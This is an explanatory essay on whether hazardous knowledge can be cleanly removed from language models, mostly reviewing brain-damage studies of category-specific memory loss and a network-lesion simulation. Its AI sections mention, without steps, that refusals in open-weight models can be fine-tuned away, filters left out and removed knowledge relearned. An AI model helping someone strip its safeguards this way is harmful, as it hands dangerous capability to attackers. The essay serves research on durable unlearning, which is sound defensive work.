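# Can dangerous knowledge be cut out of a language model? Evidence from category-specific memory loss and interpretability

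## The argument from brain damage to language models

Brain damage can cause a category-specific deficit, a loss of knowledge that is clearly worse for one kind of thing, such as animals, than for another, such as tools. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) describes four people who had this deficit after herpes encephalitis, a viral infection that often damages the temporal lobes at the sides of the brain. One of them, an electronics student, could define a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but said he did not know what a parrot was. Another, a naval officer, could explain an umbrella and a submarine but could describe a duck only as "an animal". The researchers read out the names of 48 objects and of 48 animals and plants, roughly matched for how common the words are in speech. The student gave an acceptable definition for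 79% of the objects and 8% of the living things.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, also holds a great deal of general knowledge, some of which could help a person build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If brain damage can remove a patient's knowledge of ducks but spare their knowledge of briefcases, perhaps a developer could remove the dangerous knowledge from a model but spare the rest of what it knows about biology and computing.

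The student had lost part of his semantic memory, which is general knowledge of facts, things and word meanings. It includes knowing what a cat is, but not remembering an afternoon with a particular cat, which is memory of an event. Neuropsychologists work out what a part of the brain does by looking at what a person can no longer do when that part has a lesion, which is an area of damaged tissue. The counterpart in an artificial network is ablation, in which a researcher switches off or deletes part of the network and looks at what fails. Researchers have already combined the two methods. The first case study in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* examines deliberate damage to an artificial network that models human semantic knowledge.

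### The parts of a transformer

The "neurons" of a language model are only loosely inspired by biological ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as small information-processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. All of a model's knowledge is due to its weights.

Most leading models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into word pieces and keeps a long list of numbers for each piece, a running representation of what the model has computed about it so far. Specialists call this the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the work of one layer as two additions. If $h$ is the running representation as it enters the layer, then

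$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention step, $\mathrm{Attn}$, brings in information from other word pieces. In "The capital of France is", it can carry information about "France" forward to the last word, where the model has to produce an answer. The MLP step then works on each word piece by itself:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2.$$

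Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron and determines which pattern in the running representation activates it. The function $\sigma$ determines how strongly the neuron responds (in the original design, it turns negative values into zero), and the matching column of $W_2$ determines what the neuron adds to the representation. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly moves and combines information, while MLP layers often retrieve facts. Researchers looking for a stored fact therefore tend to search the MLP layers. Since every part only adds its output to a running total, a researcher can ablate a part by leaving its term out of the sum.

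Training sets the weights. The model reads text and predicts each next word piece, and the loss measures how wrong it was: the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Training then nudges each weight downhill,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

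with $\eta$ a small step size, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Pretraining is the long initial stage. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training on chosen text. In the standard procedure any sentence can change any weight, and nothing assigns virology to one set of weights and cookery to another. If knowledge does end up sorted by subject, that has to emerge from training.

### Why developers want removal

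Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that check what users type and what the model writes. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, object that these measures restrict a model's outputs but leave the underlying capability intact, so a determined user may still draw it out. There is plenty of evidence for this. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in actual use. They also say that developers have made such attacks far more laborious, so refusals and filters do provide some protection.

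The same distinction applies to patients. Someone who can say nothing about parrots may have lost the knowledge itself (a failure of storage) or only the ability to retrieve it (a failure of access). A model that refuses is a little like the patient who still has the knowledge. No source cited here draws this parallel, and it is loose, but it reflects the worry that refusals can be bypassed to reach knowledge the model still has.

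The worry is greatest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users who run such a model on their own computers can leave out any filter meant to run alongside it, and they can fine-tune away its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer cannot recall a model after release, since copies stay in circulation even if the hosting sites take theirs down. The Singapore group estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months. Its priorities for biological and chemical security include methods for durably removing dangerous knowledge from open models and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. Closed models share some of this risk, because a thief who stole the weights would have the same freedom, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

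Some disagree that removal is the right aim, because the knowledge that could help an attacker can also help a vaccine developer. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) goes further and argues that a model should keep learning hazardous material, with a marker attached to the hazardous sentences, and then learn to refuse when the marker is absent. Lee, Han and Yun found that refusals became more selective the more of the hazardous field the model still knew. This method seems well suited to a company that controls access to its model. It presumably does much less for an open-weight model, because the knowledge is still in the weights and users can type whatever they like or train the model however they like.

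### Three tests of surgical removal

A removal counts as surgical if it passes three tests:

- Removal: the model no longer shows the target knowledge.
- Retention: the model's other knowledge is unharmed.
- Relearning: the target knowledge does not come back with ordinary further training.

Current studies measure all of these, though rarely in the same way. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) uses four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the WMDP test, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. Low accuracy right after the intervention is evidence that the knowledge was removed, and repeating the questions after retraining shows whether it has returned.

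Roland and colleagues use a finer measure, the compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls as training goes on. They then take another model's loss on, say, virology and ask how far into its training the ordinary model had reached the same loss:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{ordinary training needed to match the other model's loss}}{\text{ordinary training needed to reach the ordinary model's final loss}}.$$

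A ratio of 1 means the other model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one does. An ideal removal would leave a ratio of at least 1 on everything worth keeping and 0 on the target.

A realistic standard for removal is the performance of a model that was never trained on the material, which can be well above zero. In one experiment with children's stories, a model trained without any stories on a certain theme still scored 0.65 on that theme. This is probably because stories on different themes share most of their language, so a model learns a good deal about the missing theme from the others.

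Relearning needs a similar standard, because any capable model can learn almost anything from enough text. To test whether a capability is gone or only suppressed, Roland and colleagues fine-tune on 512 passages of the target material, around half a million word pieces. They expect that much more data would give part of the capability even to models that never saw the subject in pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) instead measures how much fine-tuning it takes to bring a model up to the level of one that learned the subject normally. With either method, the useful comparison is with a model that never learned the subject. If the knowledge returns much faster than such a model could learn it, a good part of it probably remained in the model.

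### The five premises

The argument from the patients to the models needs five premises. None of the works discussed here states it in full, so this version is a reconstruction.

1. Brain damage can destroy one category of knowledge and spare others.
2. Such a loss shows that the brain stores categories separately.
3. Language models store their knowledge in a similarly separable way.
4. Dangerous knowledge is one such category.
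5. Developers can remove, cleanly and for good, whatever a model stores separately.

If all five hold, developers can cut dangerous knowledge out of a language model and keep the rest.

Premise 1 is a bit too strong. The student failed to define about a fifth of the objects, and the naval officer failed on nearly half. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes the usual result of herpes encephalitis as a general impairment that is more severe for living things. "What a category-specific deficit is and how it is shown" covers how selective the losses are and how researchers rule out more ordinary explanations. "Why semantic dementia usually spares no category" covers a disease that erodes knowledge of nearly everything.

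Researchers have long inferred separate storage from selective loss (premise 2). Warrington and Shallice note that patients can lose the ability to recognise objects, colours, faces or letters independently of one another, and infer that these abilities have different bases in the brain. *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* describes a stroke patient who had striking trouble naming fruits and vegetables, and takes the case as support for a mental dictionary organised by category. But Panis, Torfs and colleagues (2017), in *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*, summarise an account without separate stores, in which every concept is a pattern of activity across a single shared system. Concepts differ in which properties they have and in how those properties go together, so damage can impair some categories more than others.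 "Three explanations of category-specific deficits" and "What a selective loss can prove about storage" cover this dispute.

Premise 3 takes the argument from brains to models. The main worry about it is that model neurons seldom respond to only one concept. Barez and colleagues report that a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, in which case deleting it would damage all of them. The evidence is in "How widely a single fact is spread in a language model".

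Premise 4 requires a model to store dangerous knowledge in a separate place, which it might not do even if it separates subjects neatly. "Knowledge useful to an attacker" may not be a natural grouping the way "animals" is. Lee and colleagues say that hazardous knowledge shares vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with the harmless expertise around it. "Whether dangerous knowledge forms a separate category" examines how far the two can be separated.

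Premise 5 remains, and the patients provide no evidence about it. None of the eight experiments by Warrington and Shallice tried to reteach the lost words, so they cannot show whether the losses would have passed anything like the relearning test. For models, the early evidence is mixed. Glarou and Jaggi write that further training can rapidly undo removal done after pretraining, while leaving the hazardous text out of pretraining holds up better. The relevant sections are "What happens when knowledge is removed after training" and "Training models so that knowledge can be removed".

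The premises about brains could be true while the premise about models is false, or the other way round. Roland and colleagues add small extra modules to a transformer, steer what it learns about subjects such as virology towards them during training, and later switch off the ones they do not want. A model built this way could satisfy premise 3 even if human brains kept all their knowledge in one undivided system. On the other hand, one theory that Panis and colleagues describe holds that evolution gave people specialised mechanisms for recognising living and non-living things. If that is right, brains may well divide knowledge by category, but a transformer trained on text did not evolve those mechanisms, and its knowledge could be spread quite differently.

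Evidence from patients can make separable storage in language models seem more or less plausible, but only experiments on models can settle the question. The work on patients is probably more useful for its methods, since neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what a selective loss proves, and the same question arises whenever a researcher ablates part of a network. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument for it fails, because a developer who keeps hazardous text out of the training data does not need the model to store anything separately.

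## What a category-specific deficit is and how it is shown

A patient who cannot say what a duck is may have poor sight, may have lost the word "duck" but not the knowledge, or may never have known much about ducks. To show a category-specific deficit, researchers have to rule out such explanations and find that the same patient does clearly better on the same task with another kind of thing. Premise 1, that brain damage can destroy one category of knowledge and spare others, depends on how well they have done this.

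### The four encephalitis patients

Warrington and Shallice call the 23-year-old electronics student JBR and the 48-year-old naval officer SBY. Their other two patients, KB and ING, were women aged 60 and 44 whose speech was too sparse for them to define words. All four had severe amnesia for current events, and their brain scans showed widespread damage, mostly in both temporal lobes. JBR and SBY still scored close to 100, the population average, on standard intelligence tests.

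In the main experiment, JBR and SBY tried to identify coloured pictures of 48 living things and 48 objects by name or description. Three judges accepted any reasonable evidence that the patient had the core idea. They gave no credit for naming only the broader category, such as "an animal" for a duck, or for describing visible parts such as a tail. JBR identified 43 of the objects (90%) and 3 of the living things (6%). SBY identified 75% of the objects and none of the living things.

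SBY could not name any of the 48 pictured objects, but he described 36 of them well enough to satisfy the judges. If he had been tested only on naming, he would have seemed to know as little about objects as about animals.

Warrington and Shallice also tested for the deficit with tasks that required no speech. They showed JBR real foods and objects and asked him to mime what to do with each. He mimed correctly for 65% of the objects but only 20% of the foods, so difficulty putting foods into words could not explain the deficit. KB, ING and JBR then heard a word and picked the matching picture from a set of five. All five pictures came from the same category (animals, foods or objects), so knowing only that the word meant some kind of animal, for example, did not help.

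| Patient and task | Animals or living things | Foods | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBR, identifying coloured pictures | 6% | 20% | 90% (87% in the food test) |
| SBY, identifying coloured pictures | 0% | not tested | 75% |
| SBY, identifying standard line drawings | 13% | 25% | 60% |
| JBR, matching words to pictures | 67% | 60% | 98% |
| KB, matching words to pictures | 45% | 55% | 85% |
| ING, matching words to pictures | 80% | 85% | 97% |

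Guessing would score 20% on the matching task. The patients scored higher on objects in every row, but the gap is 84 percentage points for JBR's pictures and only 17 between objects and animals for ING. Warrington and Shallice argue that the patients' other damage, of which there was a fair amount, cannot explain the pattern. JBR matched ordinary and unusual views of the same object without a mistake, which makes a basic problem with vision unlikely. Amnesia reaching back into childhood would not explain it either, since people don't learn the names of foods later than the names of tools.

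### Where the boundary runs

So far, "living things and foods" seems a reasonable description of what JBR had lost. Warrington and Shallice then gave him 12 words from each of 26 categories, which they took from published lists rather than choosing ones they suspected he had trouble with.

To allow for some words being rarer than others, they calculated how well JBR should have done in each category if only word frequency mattered. They already knew, from a separate list of 323 words, how often he could define words of a given frequency. If $p(f_i)$ is that success rate for words about as common as word $i$, the expected score for a category is

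$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{12} p(f_i).$$

A word in the second-rarest of five frequency bands, for example, added 0.58 to the expected score. JBR's scores were either close to the expected ones or far below them. He averaged more than 80% on his ten best categories and less than 10% on his ten worst, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the scores formed a single cluster.

The two clusters did not match the division between living and non-living things. JBR defined 10 of 12 body parts, the same number as for kitchen utensils and for vehicles. But he defined only 2 musical instruments, 2 kinds of cloth, 1 precious stone and 1 disease. A healthy man of similar age and occupation defined all 12 instruments, 8 cloths, 8 stones and 9 diseases, so the difficulty of the words explains only part of JBR's low scores. JBR could not correctly define any fruit, vegetables, flowers or trees.

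Other patients show some of the same exceptions. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization. A position paper* reports that knowledge of body parts tended to be impaired together with knowledge of artefacts (man-made objects), and knowledge of musical instruments together with knowledge of living things. Panis and colleagues add that knowledge of food is usually impaired along with knowledge of living things. Instruments do not always follow this pattern. GA, an encephalitis patient they studied, was strongly impaired at naming natural things but only somewhat impaired at naming man-made ones, including instruments. GA had been a professional musician, which could be a coincidence, but it may also mean that what a person knew well before the illness affects what survives it.

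JBR defined 6 of the 12 animals in this test, although in the same week he could define only 8% of the living things in the main experiment. The most likely reason is that the 12 came from a list of animals that people readily think of, whereas the main experiment included ostriches, eels and foxgloves. His knowledge of animals had shrunk to some of the most common ones, but it had not disappeared.

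Among less common words, SBY could define 94% of the abstract ones but only 50% of the concrete ones. He explained "malice" as showing bad will against somebody, but thought ink was something to put on food. JBR showed no reliable difference between abstract and concrete words, so the two men differed in what they had lost even though they had the same disease and the same broad deficit.

### The reverse pattern and narrower losses

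Some patients show the opposite of JBR's pattern. Warrington and McCarthy had reported in 1983 that VER, a stroke patient, had trouble understanding the names of objects but understood those of foods, animals and plants. Warrington and Shallice compared the categories in the two studies and found much the same division, with the spared and impaired sides swapped. Together the cases form a double dissociation, in which one patient loses X and keeps Y, and another does the reverse. This at least rules out the idea that one kind of thing is always more fragile. If living things were simply harder than objects, any sufficiently severe brain damage would produce JBR's pattern, and no patient would show VER's.

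A second such patient, YOT, had severely impaired language overall. Warrington and McCarthy (1987) again used matching tasks in *Categories of knowledge* and found that she understood objects significantly worse than foods or living things. She also had more trouble with some kinds of object than others, so "objects" may be too broad a category.

VER and YOT both had damage on the left side of the brain, in the frontoparietal region in one case and the temporoparietal region in the other, according to *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. The paper also cites a group study of people with tumours towards the back of the left temporal lobe, who showed a similar disadvantage for objects. This study is useful support because researchers chose the group by tumour position, so the result is less likely to reflect a few odd individuals they picked out.

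The narrowest loss among the early cases was in a stroke patient who had trouble naming fruits and vegetables. *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction* reports that the patient performed normally on a large battery of other tests of words and meaning. The case is more direct evidence of a selective failure to find words than of a selective loss of knowledge, because a person can fail to name something and still know a good deal about it, as SBY's results show. It is therefore less encouraging than its narrowness suggests for anyone hoping to remove a small field of knowledge.

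By the early 2000s researchers had described more than 100 patients with category-specific deficits. Capitani, Laiacona and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *What are the facts of semantic category-specific deficits?* (2003) and found 79 cases reported in enough detail to be informative. In 61 of these the patient was worse with living things, and in 18 with artefacts. They concluded that the deficits fall into three categories: animals, fruit and vegetables, and artefacts.

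Herpes encephalitis accounts for nearly half of the reported deficits for living things. According to Panis and colleagues, patients with this deficit typically have damage to the front and underside of both temporal lobes, while those who are worse with man-made objects typically have damage to left frontal and parietal areas. Deficits for living things may outnumber those for man-made objects, 61 to 18, simply because so many of the patients had a virus that tends to damage the temporal lobes. The imbalance is therefore weak evidence about how the brain organises knowledge.

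### Familiarity and visual complexity

The most damaging objection to these studies is that the animals in the tests may be harder than the tools. Most people see a mop far more often than a parrot, animals resemble one another in outline more than tools do, and a drawing of an animal may be more intricate. A patient with a general weakness would then do worse on animals without having lost anything specific to them.

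Warrington and Shallice matched their two sets of pictures for how often the words occur in print, but word frequency is a poor guide to how well people know the things the words name. In the count they used, "parrot" scores 94 and "mop" scores 16. "Saw" scores highest among the objects, at 2,900, presumably because the count included the past tense of "see".

Two papers published in 1992 showed that an apparent category-specific deficit can disappear when the test items are better matched. Funnell and Sheridan described a patient who seemed to have a deficit for living things, but the difference went away when they compared living and non-living things of equal familiarity. Stewart, Parkin and Hunkin studied a patient recovering from herpes encephalitis, the classic cause of such deficits, who had particular trouble naming living things. That difference also disappeared once they controlled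 for word frequency, familiarity and visual complexity together.

Healthy people also do better on some categories than others. Panis and colleagues cite studies in which people named complete line drawings of man-made objects faster than drawings of natural ones, and others in which natural things had the advantage when the drawings were broken into fragments. So a patient's scores on animals and objects mean little until researchers know how healthy people do on the same task. Warrington and Shallice report comparison data from one healthy man, for only one of their eight experiments, the one with 26 categories.

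They did have some answers to the familiarity objection, however. SBY took a further test with 100 line drawings that other researchers had standardised by collecting familiarity ratings. Warrington and Shallice analysed the results with a logistic model, which in outline is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times \text{familiarity} + c \times \text{word frequency} + d_{\text{category}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are numbers estimated from the data. If animals were hard for SBY only because they were unfamiliar, $b$ would absorb the difference and the category terms $d$ would all be about the same. They were not. Objects remained significantly easier than both animals and foods.

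The model did not adjust for visual complexity, but SBY also defined the same items from their spoken names. He got 10% of the animals, 25% of the foods and 65% of the objects right, almost exactly his scores with the drawings, so complicated drawings cannot explain the differences between categories. Foods are also a problem for the familiarity explanation. JBR had lost most of them, even though healthy people's ratings, collected by Shallice and a colleague, showed that foods were the most familiar kind of item for a given word frequency. The unfamiliarity of animals also cannot explain why patients such as VER do worse with objects.

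Researchers cannot defend all the published cases this way. Capitani and colleagues judged that fewer than half of them provided data that could support a statistical and theoretical interpretation. In many of the others, the researchers had not reported enough to tell whether the deficit would remain under better testing. So the reliable evidence comes from a few dozen people at most.

The way patients are selected remains a worry, even in the good cases. Shallice and Cooper (2013), in *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?*, discuss the criticism that researchers pick patients because they show a striking pattern. Some of those patients may have had unusually uneven knowledge before they fell ill. If a man never took much interest in plants, an illness that weakens all his knowledge evenly may leave him knowing hardly any plants but plenty of tools. Warrington and Shallice thought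 this unlikely for their four patients, who all showed the same pattern despite differing in age, sex, education and work. Those differences weaken the objection, but Warrington and Shallice had chosen all four because doctors had already noticed the pattern.

A better design chooses patients by their disease or operation and compares them with healthy people on the same items. Shallice and Cooper describe one such study, by Loiselle and colleagues, of abstract and concrete words. It expressed each patient's score as

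$$z = \frac{\text{patient's score} - \text{healthy mean}}{\text{healthy standard deviation}},$$

which takes account of how hard each kind of word is for healthy people. Seven patients whose surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe averaged −3.53 on concrete words and −1.06 on abstract ones. Fifteen patients with a different operation, which removed the amygdala and hippocampus on one side, averaged −2.23 and −2.24. The first group had a selective loss of the kind SBY showed, although nobody had chosen them for it. They were still impaired on the abstract words, just much less so.

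### Lost knowledge or lost access

A patient whose deficit passes all these checks may still have the knowledge but be unable to access it. The argument about language models depends on cases in which the stored knowledge itself was lost, because only those are examples of knowledge being removed.

In 1979 Warrington and Shallice proposed ways to tell whether a patient has lost knowledge or only access to it, and they restated three of them in 1984. If the knowledge is lost, the patient should fail on the same items every time, whereas with a failure of access the failed items should vary between tests. Loss should also affect rare words much more than common ones, and it should remove details before the broad category, so that the patient knows a duck is an animal but not which animal. The 1979 criteria also included cues, which should help a patient who still has the knowledge but do little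 for one who has lost it.

JBR and SBY seemed to fit the description of lost storage. JBR could define only 8% of the living things he heard named, but he gave the right broad category for 90% of them. On the long word list, he succeeded with 89% of common concrete words and 65% of less common ones. Shallice and Cooper report that other herpes encephalitis patients also tend to be consistent from one session to the next, the main reason researchers usually attribute this deficit to damaged storage.

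The test of consistency used 40 line drawings, mostly of objects, which the patients went through twice. Warrington and Shallice measured agreement between the two sessions with the contingency coefficient

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{\chi^2 + N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $\chi^2$ measures how far the results depart from what two unrelated sessions would give. $C$ is 0 if the sessions are unrelated and can reach 0.71 if they agree completely. JBR's value was 0.61. Together with his success rate of 68% in both sessions, this implies that he had the same result, right or wrong, on 36 of the 40 pictures. Two unrelated sessions would have agreed on about 22.

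SBY was less consistent. His coefficients of 0.48 for pictures and 0.33 for spoken names imply the same result in both sessions on 31 and 27 of the 40 items, where chance would give about 20. About a third of the names therefore switched between right and wrong. This consistency is statistically significant, but it seems too low for a fixed set of surviving and missing concepts. JBR's higher consistency is also limited as evidence, because he took both tests on the same day, and a problem with access might well stay the same for a few hours.

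A more serious problem is that these figures are for objects, the category the patients had mostly kept. Consistency is only informative when a patient gets a reasonable mixture of right and wrong answers, so Warrington and Shallice required scores between 20% and 80%. JBR and SBY scored too low on living things to qualify. Warrington and Shallice acknowledge that their argument about storage strictly applies only to objects. The claim that knowledge of animals was gone is extrapolated from the gaps in the patients' knowledge of tools and furniture.

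The criteria are also open to doubt. Permanent damage to the route to a piece of knowledge would produce consistent failures even if the knowledge were intact, and partly decayed knowledge might be strong enough to produce an answer on some days but not others. Word frequency is ambiguous too, because people also use the route to a common word more often, which could protect it. Broad categories may survive simply because saying "animal" takes less information than saying "duck", whether the information is missing or just hard to get at. None of the eight experiments tested cues systematically.

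JBR's results with pictures and words could reflect damage to stored knowledge or to the routes that lead to it. The results with the 40 pictures and with their spoken names agreed on only about 28 items, against 24 expected by chance. Warrington and Shallice conclude that the brain has separate visual and verbal stores of knowledge and that both were damaged. But a single store with two damaged routes, one from pictures and one from words, could also explain the results. Each route would fail on its own set of items, so a patient would be consistent within each type of test and inconsistent between them. Warrington and Shallice knew of this kind of explanation and preferred theirs, partly because the patients still knew an item's broad category when they had lost the detail. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on one of the criteria in dispute.

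Warrington and McCarthy attributed VER's difficulty with objects to a failure to access knowledge rather than a loss of it, as the title of their 1983 paper, *Category specific access dysphasia*, indicates. If they were right, the classic double dissociation pairs a patient who had probably lost knowledge of animals with one who probably still had knowledge of objects. It would still be evidence that the brain treats the two categories differently, but not that damage can erase knowledge of either one separately.

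There is some evidence that the losses are at least lasting. GA fell ill in 1990, and about two decades later, when Panis and colleagues tested him at 57, he still had a deficit that was worst for natural things. This counts against a temporary disturbance, though a permanently damaged route to the knowledge would last just as long.

### How selective the best cases are

JBR is among the most selective of the classic cases, but even he had lost some of the spared category. He missed about a third of the 40 line drawings, while Warrington and Shallice would expect any normal adult to score close to 100%. If removing virology from a model also removed a third of its chemistry, the developer would not call the removal precise.

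JBR also kept some knowledge of the damaged category, living things. He usually knew whether a living thing was an animal or a plant, could define half of the common animals, and later matched 67% of animal names to the right picture, when guessing would have given 20%. The matching test came two and a half years after the others and used pictures from books for young children, so it was probably easier, and he may have recovered a little in between. But choosing among five answers is also easier than producing a definition. His definitions alone would suggest that he had lost nearly all his knowledge of living things, even though his matching scores alone would suggest that he had kept most of it.

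## Three explanations of category-specific deficits

Even if JBR had lost his stored knowledge of most living things and kept most of what he knew about objects, his brain may not have stored the two separately. The virus might have destroyed something that people use more for animals than for tools, such as knowledge of what things look like. Or it might have damaged his knowledge of everything, but his knowledge of animals most, because animals are easy to confuse with one another. We can rely on Premise 2, that a selective loss shows that the brain stores categories separately, only if explanations like these fail.

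Researchers have proposed three theories to explain category-specific deficits. In the domain account, the brain has separate systems for different kinds of things, such as animals. In the feature-type account, it has separate systems for different kinds of information, such as appearance and use. In the similarity account, it has only one system, and some categories are more vulnerable than others because of how closely their members resemble each other.

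### Separate systems for animals, plants and tools

Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, argue that evolution gave people distinct neural systems for knowledge of animate and inanimate things, so brain damage can impair one and spare the other. Our ancestors presumably benefited from recognising predators, food plants and other people quickly. The account allows only a few such domains, which Mahon and Caramazza (2009), in *Concepts and Categories*, limit to animals, plants, other people and tools.

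The best-known evidence is Caramazza and Shelton's patient EW, who was worse at naming animals than at naming non-living things or fruit and vegetables. EW also had trouble with questions about animals, whether they concerned appearance (does a whale have legs?) or other facts (are dogs domestic animals?), but had no difficulty with the same types of question about other things. The deficit was therefore specific to one category and affected more than one type of knowledge about it.

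EW also found it hard to judge whether a picture showed a real or an invented animal. Researchers usually take this task to test a stage of recognition that comes before meaning, so EW may have had a visual problem as well. Mahon and Caramazza describe another patient, KC, who had the same trouble with names and questions but was fairly good at telling real animals from invented ones, so a visual problem cannot explain every case of this kind.

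Other patients have similarly narrow deficits. Some are worse with fruit and vegetables than with anything else. A patient called APA had lost knowledge of people and was severely impaired at naming famous people, despite having no problem recognising faces as such. *Neural subsystems for object knowledge* describes KR, who could not name animals by sight or sound but easily named other living things. KR could not say what colour an elephant is, but could tell correctly coloured animals from wrongly coloured ones by looking. KR had evidently kept some knowledge of animals' colours, and could use it when looking at a picture but not when answering in words. Even a deficit confined to one category may therefore leave some knowledge of that category intact.

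JBR's own results are hard to reconcile with the domain account. Besides living things, he had lost knowledge of musical instruments, cloth and precious stones, and no plausible evolved system would group those with animals. Mahon and Caramazza reply that, in later patients, knowledge of musical instruments has been impaired independently of knowledge of living things, and knowledge of body parts independently of knowledge of objects. On this view, JBR's illness damaged several systems at once. That is believable for a man with widespread damage to both temporal lobes, but it makes the account hard to refute, because a defender can explain any odd mixture of losses as damage to more than one system.

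Brain scans show that when people who have been blind from birth hear words, several areas of their brains respond more to man-made objects than to animals, as the same areas do in sighted people. People who have never seen anything cannot have sorted animals from tools by how they look. Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017), in *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, call this finding important support for the domain account, although they favour a different one.

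However, another area on the underside of the brain, towards the outer edge, responds more to animals in sighted people but not in blind people. This does not refute the account, because an evolved system for animals might need visual input to develop. The missing preference still matters, because animals are the category for which most patients have a deficit. Scans of sighted people are ambiguous too. In *Précis of White matter connectivity explains category-specific brain activation and impairment*, Chen cites later studies suggesting that differences in perception or experience may produce some of the category patterns. In one of them, experts on cars and birds used brain areas involved in recognising faces when they looked at the things they knew well.

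### Separate systems for appearance and use

Warrington and Shallice had proposed a different explanation for their patients' deficits, that the brain stores sensory knowledge separately from functional knowledge (what a thing does or is for). *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) gives the example that people distinguish a leopard from similar animals mainly by how it looks, and a desk from other furniture mainly by what it is for. Losing sensory knowledge would then impair knowledge of animals more than knowledge of furniture and tools, and losing functional knowledge would do the reverse.

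This account explains the odd categories well. People distinguish cloths and gemstones largely by look and feel, so it makes sense that JBR lost these together with animals. YOT, who had trouble with most objects, still knew about very large outdoor ones such as bridges and windmills, which people see but do not handle. The account also fits the locations of the damage. Panis and colleagues describe a proposal that each kind of knowledge depends on the brain areas through which people acquired it. The front of the temporal lobes, the usual site of damage in patients like JBR, combines information from sight, sound, smell and taste. The frontal and parietal areas linked to the opposite deficit hold memories of touch and movement, which people have of their own bodies as well as of tools.

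An obvious difficulty is that a patient who has lost only sensory knowledge should still know what animals do. JBR should have been able to say that people keep parrots as pets and that some parrots talk, but he said he did not know what a parrot was. Farah and McClelland list several other patients with the same problem. One of them could identify only 58% of animals from descriptions that did not mention appearance, such as "king of the jungle" for a lion, although healthy people had rated the descriptions easy.

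Farah and McClelland built an artificial network to test whether the feature-type account could explain this. To estimate how much people rely on each type of feature, they first gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the living things and objects from Warrington and Shallice's study. Half the students underlined every description of appearance, and the other half underlined every description of what the thing does or is for. The definitions of living things contained an average of 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. For objects the averages were 1.57 and 1.11, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. These results supported the original theory's assumption that knowledge of living things depends mostly on appearance, but not its assumption that knowledge of objects depends mostly on use. Dictionary definitions are only a rough guide, since they leave out much of what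 people know.

The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meanings. Of the meaning units, 60 were visual and 20 functional. Names and pictures had no direct connection, so the network could only get from one to the other through the meaning units. Each unit's input was the sum of the activations of the units connected to it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection:

$$\text{input}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j.$$

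Farah and McClelland trained the network on ten living things and ten objects, each represented by a random pattern of activity. On average, a living thing used 16.1 visual units and 2.1 functional units, and an object used 9.4 and 6.7, which matches the ratios from the dictionary study. The network learned to produce the right meaning and name when given a picture, and the right meaning and picture when given a name. No part of it was set aside for living things or for objects.

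If a lesion destroys every visual unit, the share of its meaning that an average item loses is

$$\frac{16.1}{16.1+2.1} \approx 88\% \ \text{(living things)}, \qquad \frac{9.4}{9.4+6.7} \approx 58\% \ \text{(objects)}.$$

Destroying every functional unit instead removes about 12% of a living thing's representation and 42% of an object's. Farah and McClelland randomly ablated different shares of each type of unit and tested the network on matching names with pictures. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right item than to any of the other 19, so guessing would score 5%.

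| Units destroyed | Living things, after visual damage | Objects, after visual damage | Living things, after functional damage | Objects, after functional damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

The network reproduced both sides of the double dissociation. With nearly all the visual units removed, it performed at chance on living things but still got 73% of the objects right. It had trouble only with objects when nearly all the functional units were removed. A researcher who saw only these scores might easily conclude that the visual units stored knowledge of living things.

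The sharpest fall in the table is for living things, from 70% to 22%, as visual damage rises from 60% to 80%. If a lesion destroys a share $d$ of the visual units, an item with $V$ visual and $F$ functional units keeps on average

$$(1-d)V + F$$

of them. At 80% damage, that leaves a living thing with about 5.3 of its 18.2 units and an object with about 8.6 of its 16.1. Objects have enough functional units to fall back on, and living things do not.

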